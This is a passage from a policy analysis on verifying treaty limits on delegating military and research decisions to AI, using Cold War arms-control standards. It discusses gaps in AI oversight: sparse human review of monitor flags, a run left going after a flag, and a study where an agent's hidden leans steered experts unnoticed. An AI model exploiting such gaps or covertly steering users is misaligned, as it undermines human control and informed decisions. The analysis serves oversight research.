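# Adequate Verification of Limits on Delegating Decisions to AI When Cheating Is Gradual

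## The adequacy standard and the agreements it would judge

Adequate verification is a standard that the United States used in the 1970s to decide whether it could safely enter an arms control agreement with the Soviet Union. American officials needed high confidence that they would catch any militarily significant breach early enough to offset the advantage, but they did not need to be able to catch every breach. Governments and researchers now discuss limits that would reserve certain decisions for humans rather than artificial intelligence (AI). A party could break such a limit secretly and gradually, and it is unclear whether the standard would work against that kind of cheating.

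### What Washington and Beijing announced

The most prominent limit of this sort dates from November 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, covers the interview.

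Bessent described the agreement in ways that imply different limits. Besides the sentence about "any military decisions", he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The broadest limit would cover even software that picks a supply route. The narrowest covers only the start of a large operation and does not settle whether a human or AI chooses the targets once it is under way. Bessent also referred to other safeguards, which the report does not list.

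The Chinese account is narrower still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official English readout, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout doesn't mention military decisions, and the passage gives Xi's view of what should happen, not a commitment by either president. The readout does record an agreement on an action plan for what Beijing calls "strategic stability", so Beijing was willing to report at least some agreements. The omission is weak evidence that the military understanding is looser than Bessent made it sound, since governments choose what goes into a readout and Beijing may have left out a real commitment. But if only one party has described a limit in public, the other can later claim,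 truthfully or not, to have understood something else.

A small precedent gives some reason for caution. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said in a fact sheet that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). When asked about the term the same weekend, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China respects the American choice, which is much weaker than agreeing to use the term (*China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, Xinhua, 2026). The label itself matters little, but the two governments plainly did not mean the same thing by "agreed".

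Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions any way to check compliance. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The two countries did agree in September on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and on a communication channel for serious incidents, which some observers likened to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that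 he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

An incident channel is useful for an accident that both governments want to contain, but much less useful against cheating, because a government that secretly hands decisions to AI has no reason to report itself. The other government could use the channel to ask about cheating, but it would need some other source of information to know it should ask.

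### Monitoring, verification and delegation

Arms control specialists separate two activities that ordinary speech runs together. *Monitoring* means collecting information about what another party does, for instance by satellite photography or through inspectors' visits. *Verification* means judging from that information whether the party is keeping an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, which the US Congress's research arm published in December 2011, breaks a verification regime into five components:

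- treaty language, which fixes what the parties may and may not do;
- monitoring;
- analysis, in which specialists sort the raw data, compare sources and build up a picture of the other country's activities;
- evaluation, in which political leaders decide whether that picture amounts to compliance;
- resolution, which covers everything a country may do about a suspected breach, from a diplomatic query to leaving the treaty.

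Evaluation is on this account essentially a political process, because analysis nearly always leaves some uncertainty and somebody has to decide how much of it is tolerable. (Some writers go further and treat adequacy itself as a political settlement.)

New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, shows what verification can involve. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 exchanges of notifications, 16 American inspections in Russia and 17 Russian inspections in the United States in the treaty's first 11 months in force. Inspectors went to missile and bomber bases, storage facilities, test ranges and other sites. The treaty, the last nuclear arms pact between the two countries, expired in February 2026, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump wants a replacement that includes China, but China has little more than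 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and so has less reason to accept limits.

Of the five components, the Trump-Xi understanding has a spoken version of the first, and the dialogue and the incident channel may provide a forum for the last. Monitoring exists in one sense, since large powers run satellites, radars and electronic surveillance whether or not they have a treaty to check. But governments did not build these systems to find out whether a person or a program made a decision.

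*Delegation* here means letting an AI system make a decision, or letting it settle the decision while a person only signs. The definition includes the second case because Bessent's word was "involved", and an officer who approves every machine recommendation within two seconds is involved but has still delegated the decisions. A *reserved decision* is one that a person must make under the agreement. A *delegation limit* is a rule that names reserved decisions or caps the share of decisions left to AI. *Hidden delegation* is delegation that exceeds the limit and that a party conceals.

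### The three parts of the test

The adequacy standard took shape in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the US-Soviet negotiations of the 1970s over long-range nuclear weapons. The second treaty, SALT II, limited each side to 2,250 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. When President Jimmy Carter submitted it to the Senate, many senators expected the Soviet Union to cheat. Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, defended the treaty by arguing that the United States could detect cheating on a dangerous scale in time to respond.

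The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), from the same summer, gives the reasoning more fully. Thomas Milburn, a professor of psychology and public policy, and Kenneth Watman, a doctoral candidate, wrote it for a simulated Senate hearing at Ohio State University. It is an academic paper with no official authority, but it shows how supporters of the treaty argued.

Milburn and Watman agreed that the Soviets were untrustworthy but set that objection aside because verification was the substitute for trust. They also observed that no judge had compulsory jurisdiction over the two powers, so proving a technical breach would win the United States nothing in itself. Verification was worth having only because it protected the treaty's benefits, so the right amount was whatever protected them. They concluded that verification is adequate when it makes the "chances of timely discovery high enough to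 deter a significant violation".

The standard has three parts, and a regime must satisfy all of them.

The violation must be *significant*. Milburn and Watman's worst case was a secret Soviet program followed by the sudden deployment of enough weapons to matter strategically. A smaller violation might be illegal and irritating, but the United States could tolerate it. The *significance threshold* is the size of advantage at which a violation endangers the other party. It depends on what the other party already has. A dozen extra warheads make little difference to a country with 5,000 warheads but a larger difference to a country with 50.

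Detection must come *in time*. The *time to significance* is how long the cheating takes to build an advantage as large as the threshold. The *detection delay* is the time from the start of the violation to the first alarm it causes. The delay must be shorter than the time to significance by a comfortable margin, because the injured party still has to decide how to respond and then act.

A *response* must be able to offset the advantage. The Congressional Research Service described several possible responses, including changing a country's own forces to cancel the violator's gain and, at the extreme, withdrawing from the treaty. If nothing could cancel the gain, early warning would be of little use. Detection also helps deter cheating, because a government that expects to lose whatever it gains has less reason to start. It does not deter a government that thinks its rival will see the evidence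 and do nothing.

For the weapons of the 1970s there was a decent argument that verification could meet all this. Milburn and Watman divided a new weapon's life into research, development, testing, production and deployment, and held that the United States had a fair to excellent chance of detecting every stage except research. They then supposed, pessimistically, that each of the other four stages had only an even chance of detection. The chance that all four escape notice is

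0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625,

or about 6 percent. A major program also took at least ten years from research to deployment, so an alarm at almost any stage would leave years for a response.

This calculation overstates the chance of detection because it treats the four stages as independent. A state that is good at hiding missile tests is probably good at hiding missile factories too. If so, its chance of escaping detection entirely is higher than 6 percent, even with the same odds at each stage. The argument still has force, because a big weapons program produces evidence repeatedly, at different places and over many years, and the cheater has to escape detection every time.

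### From "adequate" to "effective"

The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating agreements already in force and regarded the standard of the 1970s as too lax. It asked instead for *effective verification*, which still required detecting militarily significant violations in time but also required detecting smaller violations that call for a political response even though they don't change the military balance. There is a reasonable case for the added requirement. A government that lets small breaches pass may lead its rival to expect that larger ones will pass too, and a series of small breaches provides evidence about the rival's intentions that no single breach does.

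In practice the two standards were closer than the argument over them suggests. In 2011 the Congressional Research Service explained that by "effectively verifiable" the United States had meant confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, which was the older test of adequacy. Milburn and Watman, writing about adequacy in 1979, wanted timely warning of the worst case, but also of less drastic behavior and of trends that would reveal a Soviet intention to abandon the treaty's restraints. Two documents cannot establish how officials in each administration weighed particular cases. They do suggest that supporters of the laxer standard cared about small violations when these were signs of such an intention, and that the stricter standard, when defined, still depended on military significance.

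The overlap matters for delegation limits because, if cheating is gradual, a verifier may only ever see small violations that suggest a trend.

### Which limits the test would have to judge

The Trump-Xi understanding concerns military force. The likely reason to cheat is speed, because a commander who lets AI make a decision need not wait for a person to think about it. This advantage could go unused through years of peace and then appear all at once in a crisis. It resembles Milburn and Watman's sudden deployment, except that nobody has to build or move anything first.

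Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval, have had a forum of their own for longer. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects, met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. In preparation, their group of experts had been working under a 2023 mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on such weapons, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. Consensus gives every party a veto, including the states with the most advanced programs. Counting weapons is familiar work for verifiers, but a count of drones would not show whether a person approves each strike. The same drone can be used either way, depending on its software and its operators' orders.

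AI research done by AI is a more recent candidate, and it figures in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026. It involves no weapon. A party that secretly delegated more of its research to AI than the limit allowed would hope to make faster progress. Some of that progress would be better AI, to which it could delegate still more research, so its advantage might compound, unlike that of a hidden missile stockpile. Some AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research they delegate, but for their own purposes rather than to satisfy a foreign government.

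### Why gradual delegation strains the test

SALT II limited physical objects, so American satellites could watch silos under construction and count submarines in the yards, and analysts could follow the railways, factories and power supplies that a weapons program needs. Delegating decisions to AI has few such outward signs. When a headquarters lets an AI system settle one more class of decisions, the building, the officers and the signatures on the orders stay the same. The cheater also doesn't have to pass through four visible stages. It may already run the necessary system legally, for decisions that the agreement leaves to AI, and the violation may consist of changing a setting. If that change is the only detectable event, the chance of escape at Milburn and Watman's pessimistic odds rises from 6 percent to one half.

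The significance part of the test has a separate problem. If a party transfers reserved decisions to AI a few at a time, no single transfer endangers the other party. A verifier who judges each transfer by itself will correctly find each one insignificant, even as the total passes the significance threshold.

One extra missile is not significant either, but it still exists after the violation. A verifier who overlooks the first ten illegal missiles can still find eleven at the next inspection, because the earlier ones are still there to count. Past decisions leave no comparable stock to count. Unless somebody keeps trustworthy records of who or what made each decision, the verifier has to infer the extent of delegation from the organization's conduct, and the effect of each small step may be too slight to distinguish from ordinary variation in how the organization works.

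Compounding makes it harder to detect the advantage in time. If each step makes the next one easier, the advantage grows slowly at first and quickly later. There is then very little to see for most of the time before the advantage becomes significant, and once it is plain, there may be little time left to respond.

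## Stating the limit so that a breach can be measured

An analyst who counted 2,260 Soviet missiles and bombers would have known that the Soviet Union was ten over the SALT II ceiling of 2,250. Even with free access to a rival's headquarters, an analyst couldn't measure a breach of the limit "humans should always be involved," because it doesn't specify anything to count.

Every part of the adequacy test depends on a measurable quantity. Judging whether a violation is significant requires relating the amount of delegation to the advantage it gives. Measuring the detection delay requires a definition of a violation, so that the delay has a starting point. And a government cannot choose a response that offsets the violator's gain without knowing how large that gain is.

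### Three ways to write the limit

The most direct way to state the limit is to list the decisions reserved for humans. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest some candidates in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Their examples, all from AI research, are approving a costly training run, scaling up an experiment, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). They found it unclear which decisions the companies would commit to reserving for humans. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), offers some useful criteria for choosing what goes on the list, including how severe a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it.

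If a limit lists the decisions that people must make, a small breach is one listed decision that AI made, which is at least easy to count. But a party can also follow the list while defeating its purpose. If a person must approve every training run above a certain size, a laboratory can split one large run into five that each fall below that size. It can also let AI choose which runs to propose and what evidence to attach, until the person has only one option left.

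The second form is a cap on the share of work that AI leads. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published roughly this kind of figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. To "lead" a task here means to do most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. This is the fourth level on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy).

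A cap needs a unit, and the choice of unit greatly changes the result. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1. Measured in hours, AI did about six-sevenths of the work that month, while it led about a quarter of it.

A cap also needs a rater to assign automation levels. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built its index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records, sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the work was done, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels. That may be sensible for a company's own use, but in a treaty it would let a party's AI judge that same party's AI.

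Under a 25 percent cap, a reading of 26 percent would be a small breach, and a few lenient or harsh ratings could produce or remove it. There is a lot of room for lenient rating because more than 90 percent of Anthropic's work is at level 3 ("AI collaborates") or above, so at least 64 percent is one level below "AI leads". If raters put a tenth of that work on the wrong side of the line, the reading moves by about six points.

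An average can hide full delegation in some lines of research. A laboratory with 20 lines of research of equal size could hand five entirely to AI, keep the other 15 free of AI leadership, and report exactly 25 percent. If those five lines are the ones that improve AI itself, the cap fails to limit delegation where it matters most. Pistillo and colleagues recognize this problem and want companies to flag every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks.

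The third form is a minimum quality of human review. Negotiators on autonomous weapons call the underlying idea "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) explains it as requiring that people understand how a system reaches its decisions and can intervene effectively. The paper notes that the term has no universally accepted definition and that its supporters disagree about how to apply it. Drafters would need something easier to measure, such as a minimum time per decision, a maximum number of decisions per reviewer, or a share of planted errors that reviewers must catch.

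If the agreement requires five minutes of review per decision, a reviewer who spends four commits a small breach. The breach can grow without anyone ordering it, because the workload rises and the number of reviewers doesn't. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Review time is also easy to fake, since a reviewer can open a file and wait.

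The third form comes closest to what a delegation limit is for, and it is the hardest to measure. A list is much easier to count, but also much easier to follow on paper without real review. A workable agreement would probably need a list and some test of the review behind each signature.

### What a signature can hide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In its economic model, a principal (the boss) hires an agent (the subordinate) to look for projects and can always overrule the agent. But a principal who knows little about the projects does better to sign off on whatever the agent recommends than to risk picking a worse one, so the agent has real authority without any formal authority.

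Let *E* be the probability that the principal learns what the projects are worth, and *e* the probability that the agent does. An informed principal picks the project that suits her best. If only the agent is informed, she approves his choice. His recommendation therefore settles a share of cases equal to

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the agent is informed 90 percent of the time. If the principal is informed 60 percent of the time, the agent settles 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 percent of cases. If she is informed only 30 percent of the time, he settles 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent. She signs every approved project either way, so an inspector who checks signatures sees no change.

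The model also suggests why her attention might drop. Write *B* for the value to her of the best project, α for the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favorite, and *g*(*E*) for the cost of informing herself. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

If the agent's performance stays fixed, each extra unit of *E* is worth *B*(1 − *e*α) to her before costs. This is 0.6*B* with a mediocre agent (*e* = 0.5, α = 0.8) and just under 0.1*B* with an excellent one (*e* = 0.95, α = 0.95), so she gains less from checking a better agent. An organization that keeps upgrading its AI can therefore slide into delegation through individually sensible choices about where people spend their time.

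Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates with careers and interests of their own, but their argument carries over to AI because it rests mainly on who has the information. They also found that overload and urgent decisions shift real authority downward, and both are common in AI research. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction between real and formal authority to commercial AI systems, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

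In a company, a principal who approves good proposals without reading them loses little. But when a state does this under an arms control treaty, the other party still loses what it bargained for, because part of the gain from hidden delegation is the speed of approving decisions without thinking about them.

### How far the delegation has gone

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies. They divide it into execution, review and decision-making, and the public evidence differs greatly among the three.

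Delegation has gone furthest in execution. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in November 2026. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor.

Review has been delegated almost as far. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, the weekly total must be 50 to 100 million, of which people review between one in a million and one in two million. OpenAI's disclosures imply that between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of its agents' coding sessions are sent for review. These figures cover only dedicated safety review, so they understate how much agent output people see, because employees also see some in their ordinary work.

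Decision-making is the least advanced. People still set the broad directions of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues treat the rise in AI-led work, from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, as an early sign that this is changing. Their opening summary goes further and infers that AI is increasingly taking over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The 26 percent figure can't support that, because work counts as AI-led even when a person approves the output, and the index doesn't measure how much that approval is worth.

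Their proposed measures would help. For review, they want companies to report the share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss, and the time from an agent's action to its repair. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. For the direction of research, they propose reporting the level of automation for each category of task and how much computing power agents may allocate at their own discretion. For authorization, companies would publish lists of the decisions that may not be delegated to AI and describe every case in which an AI agent made one anyway.

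The most useful measure for a delegation limit is the override rate, the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that people reject. A tester adds a proposal with a known defect to the queue and records whether the responsible person rejects it. The proposal might be a plan to deploy a model based on a botched safety test. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the override rate is a rough estimate of *E*, which signatures do not show. Other fields use similar tests. American airport security adds fictitious weapons to screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester already knows.

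Pistillo and colleagues designed these measures for American companies reporting to their own government, and a rival state would find them much harder to use. People and AI systems behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how well reviewers normally perform. A cheating state would have a strong reason to warn its reviewers that planted proposals were coming. To prevent that, foreign inspectors would have to insert convincing proposals into secret research without the host's help, and few governments would allow it.

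### The trial with randomly assigned advice

Pistillo and colleagues argue that approval may not amount to a human decision, citing a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favored. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences. Each analyzed data with an AI coding agent, estimated the effect of an advisory program on a fictional farming cooperative, and recommended expanding or ending it.

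The task involved four analytical decisions and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports that participants could, for example, measure output by the hectare or by operating cost, and assess all the member farms or only the enrolled ones. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and participants did not know this. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, adds that the hidden instructions required the agent to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

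The 86 percent refers to the four analytical decisions. Coin flips alone would produce 50 percent agreement, so the excess is what counts. Suppose the agent's lean settles a share *d* of decisions, and the participant's own view settles the rest and matches the lean half the time. Then

*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86, which gives *d* = 0.72.

This is consistent with the study's own estimate that the agent's randomly assigned preference shifted choices by 72 percentage points. On this reading, the preference determined nearly three-quarters of the analytical decisions.

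The final recommendation is closer to a go/no-go decision, and the direct effect on it was much weaker, at 17 points (*p* = 0.069, not significant by the usual standard). The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four analytical leans that came before it. In an exploratory analysis, those leans alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. A treaty that reserved only the final decision for humans might leave most of the substance of that decision to AI.

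An inspector who interviewed the participants would not have discovered this, because they would have sincerely reported using their own judgment. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The findings call for caution because the sample was small, the cooperative was imaginary, and, as KIberblick notes, the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. More fundamentally, a person who accepts a good argument has arguably made a decision, and Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to separate people who were persuaded from people who just went along. The AI's help was also valuable. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6 percent of analyses done with AI, against 55 percent of those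 done without. States would be reluctant to forbid advice of that quality, so any realistic limit has to distinguish advice from delegation.

The trial also shows a gap in the override measure. Both options were defensible, so there was no error to catch. A reviewer could reject every planted error and still let the agent settle most of the judgment calls. The researchers suggest several remedies, and one of them, asking for the user's position before the agent gives its own, might narrow the gap. If reviewers had to file their views first, inspectors could compare those views with the final decisions, though a cheater could have AI write the views too.

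### The moving baseline

Even when a breach is well defined, inspectors need a baseline to detect it, because they mostly see indirect signs such as quick approvals, AI-drafted reasoning and few human edits. They need to know how common these signs would be if a party were complying, and that changes over time. An inspector who had used Anthropic's level of AI-led work in February 2026 as the baseline would have found at least a 26-fold excess in August, although no limit was in force and so nobody was cheating.

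Updating the baseline from a party's own recent record creates the opposite problem, because a party that cheats slowly enough makes each year's violation part of the next year's baseline. The other party's record could be used instead, but the two may lawfully automate at different speeds, or both may be cheating. Data from before the agreement won't solve this either, because Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down.

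Outsiders also have trouble establishing the current level. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI evaluator METR had unusually deep access to the company, probably more than a rival state's inspectors would get. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

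A minimum override rate has the advantage of not depending on how much AI everyone else uses. For example, the agreement could require reviewers to catch 80 percent of planted flaws. The parties would still have to keep the test equally hard as AI proposals become more sophisticated.

### Two states and 200 decisions a month

In a hypothetical example, two rival states agree on a list of AI research decisions that people must make. Each month, inspectors sample 200 of these decisions in each state and check the records for signs that AI made the decision.

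Under honest compliance, 2 percent of sampled decisions look improperly delegated. Some scientists approve things late at night and leave no notes. When a party delegates secretly and hides most of the traces, the figure is 3 percent. The expected monthly counts are

200 × 0.02 = 4 under compliance, and 200 × 0.03 = 6 under hidden delegation.

The whole visible effect of the violation is two extra suspicious cases a month, a difference that chance alone will often produce.

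The inspectors also can't tell from the extra percentage point how much the party has delegated. Suppose it has delegated 5 percent of the reserved decisions, and 22 percent of those look suspicious. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.22 = 3 percent. Now suppose it has delegated half of them but hides the traces so well that only 4 percent look suspicious. The overall rate is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04, which is also 3 percent, even though the violation is ten times as large. To tell the two cases apart, the inspectors would need an independent estimate of how often a delegated decision leaves a visible trace.

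The 2 percent figure also has to be kept up to date. If scientists lawfully come to rely on AI for drafting and advice, honest records may look suspicious in 3 percent of cases, and a compliant state would then produce six suspicious records a month. The example holds the honest rate at 2 percent, which assumes that the two states have agreed on a way to keep measuring it.

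## Estimating the advantage that hidden delegation builds up

Inspectors who find too many suspicious approvals have reason to think that a state is breaking the limit, but they don't know how much it gains by doing so. The gain is decisive under the adequacy standard, because a violation is significant only if it could endanger the other party. American officials could estimate the gain from nuclear violations largely by looking at their own forces.

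### Why Russian cheating looked harmless in 2010

While the Senate was considering New START in 2010, the State Department sent Congress a classified report on verification. The Washington Times (2010) obtained an unclassified section. The department judged that Russian cheating would have "little effect if any" on American second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. It considered American missiles, submarines and bombers adequate to cope with whatever Russia might add. The United States could also "upload" extra warheads onto missiles and bombers that had room for them.

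James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that even large-scale Russian cheating would not affect American submarines at sea or bombers on alert. An attacker can destroy a missile silo because it stays in one place, but extra warheads don't help against a submarine the attacker can't find. So beyond some point, each hidden warhead adds almost nothing to Russia's ability to disarm the United States.

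General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, agreed that cheating on the New START treaty would be of little consequence. Senator John McCain then asked what the point of the treaty was if cheating had no consequences. Chilton clarified that cheating would have an effect, but that the United States would detect "significant cheating". *New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010), a brief for the Arms Control Association, offers a better answer to McCain. Verified limits keep military planners from assuming the worst about the other side, which lowers spending and eases tension in a crisis. A treaty can have these benefits even if a cheater would gain little.

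Obama officials argued that the United States needed less verification than before. Paula DeSutter, who had run the State Department's verification bureau under George W. Bush, argued the opposite in *Verification and the New START Treaty* (2010). She wrote that at lower numbers cheating becomes "more dangerous and destabilizing", especially without robust missile defenses. The arithmetic supports this up to a point, since 300 hidden warheads are 5 percent of the 6,000 that the 1991 START treaty allowed but 19 percent of New START's 1,550.

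The two positions are compatible because the State Department was describing American forces as they stood, while DeSutter was describing what happens as forces shrink. As long as enough submarines stay hidden at sea, the percentage matters little. If a country had only a few submarines, or if the other side learned to find them, the same 300 warheads could be decisive. DeSutter also wanted officials to weigh the other party's record of compliance and how hard it would be to keep a violator from benefiting from cheating.

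### Whether delegation has a similar ceiling

Hidden delegation can keep widening a state's lead even if the speedup it provides stops growing. A state cannot delegate more than all of its decisions, and there is probably some limit to how much delegation can speed up its research. But a state whose research is a constant 10 percent faster than its rival's still pulls further ahead for as long as it cheats.

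The military value of the lead might have a ceiling. Better AI does not automatically reveal where submarines are, and a country with a secure second-strike force could perhaps tolerate a rival whose AI was well ahead of its own. This argument has some weight, but it is much weaker than the judgment of 2010, because American officials then knew what a Russian warhead could do, while nobody knows as well what an AI system two years ahead of today's could do to submarine detection, missile defense or military networks.

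Uploading also has only a poor equivalent. The most direct response to hidden delegation is to delegate as much as the cheater does. This stops the gap from widening but does not close it, because if one state is 20 percent ahead and both then improve at the same percentage rate, the lead stays at 20 percent. The responding state also gives up the human control it signed the agreement to keep.

### What the lead is a lead in

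Expressing the significance threshold as a number requires a unit. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use it to help pace their development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), called it an excellent research tool but pointed out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

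Measuring only pretraining loss can miss a large part of the lead. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a verifier who looked only at loss would have estimated the lead at about zero.

The second capability score is 17 percent higher than the first, but that percentage is meaningless if the scale's zero is arbitrary, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The tests behind such scores also become less informative over time. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

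A government could choose the threshold by working backwards from a harm. For example, it could estimate how large a lead a rival's AI would need to find flaws in the government's military networks faster than staff could repair them, then set the threshold somewhat lower to allow for error. It helps to convert the lead into time. If the honest state's capability grows by half each year, a 20 percent lead is about five and a half months, the time the honest state needs to reach the cheater's current level.

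Suppose that the two hypothetical states have agreed on a measure with a true zero and that a 20 percent lead is significant. The 20 percent figure and the growth rates below are illustrative.

### Three ways the lead could grow

The two states start with equal capability. Let *t* be the number of years since one of them began delegating secretly, and let *R* be the cheater's capability divided by the honest state's. The lead is *R* − 1, and it reaches the significance threshold when *R* = 1.2.

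In the *steady* pattern, hidden delegation adds the same amount every year, as it might if it only saved senior scientists some time. At 10 percentage points a year,

*R* = 1 + 0.10*t*,

and the time to significance is 0.20/0.10 = 2 years, or 24 months.

In the *compounding* pattern, each gain helps to produce the next. The cheater's capability grows faster than the honest state's by an extra rate of 0.10 a year, so

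*R* = e^(0.10*t*).

Setting this equal to 1.2 gives *t* = ln(1.2)/0.10 = 1.82 years, or about 22 months.

In the *accelerating* pattern, the extra rate grows as well. Better AI makes better decisions, so the cheater gains more from each decision it hands over and has reason to hand over more of them. The extra rate starts at 0.10 and grows continuously at a rate of 1 a year, which doubles it about every eight months. At time *t* it is 0.10e^*t*. Adding it up from the start to time *t* gives 0.10(e^*t* − 1), and therefore

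*R* = exp(0.10(e^*t* − 1)).

This reaches 1.2 when e^*t* = 1 + ln(1.2)/0.10 = 2.82, so *t* = ln(2.82) = 1.04 years, or about 12.5 months.

| Months of hidden delegation | Steady | Compounding | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.7% |
| 12 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| 18 | 15.0% | 16.2% | 41.6% |
| 24 | 20.0% | 22.1% | 89.4% |

Steady and compounding growth differ by roughly (0.10*t*)²/2 after *t* years, which is half a percentage point after one year and about two points after two. Confusing them would therefore not seriously affect planning. Accelerating growth also looks harmless at first. At six months it is less than two points above steady growth, well within the error of any plausible measure of AI capability, but by the end of the second year the lead is 89 percent.

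The accelerating pattern is also much less sensitive to the other assumptions. If *a* is the starting extra rate, *b* the rate at which it grows, and *L* the lead that counts as significant, the time to significance is

*T* = (1/*b*) ln(1 + *b* ln(1 + *L*)/*a*).

If the two states have set the threshold too low and the honest one could tolerate a 50 percent lead, the cheater needs three more years to reach that lead under steady growth, but only seven more months under accelerating growth. If the cheater instead starts at half the rate, perhaps to avoid notice, the time needed doubles under steady or compounding growth, but rises only from 12.5 months to about 18.5 under accelerating growth.

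It therefore matters much more whether the extra rate grows than whether the lead is 15 percent or 25 percent when it becomes dangerous.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

No government has published an estimate of what hidden delegation would be worth. The closest evidence comes from companies that delegate research openly.

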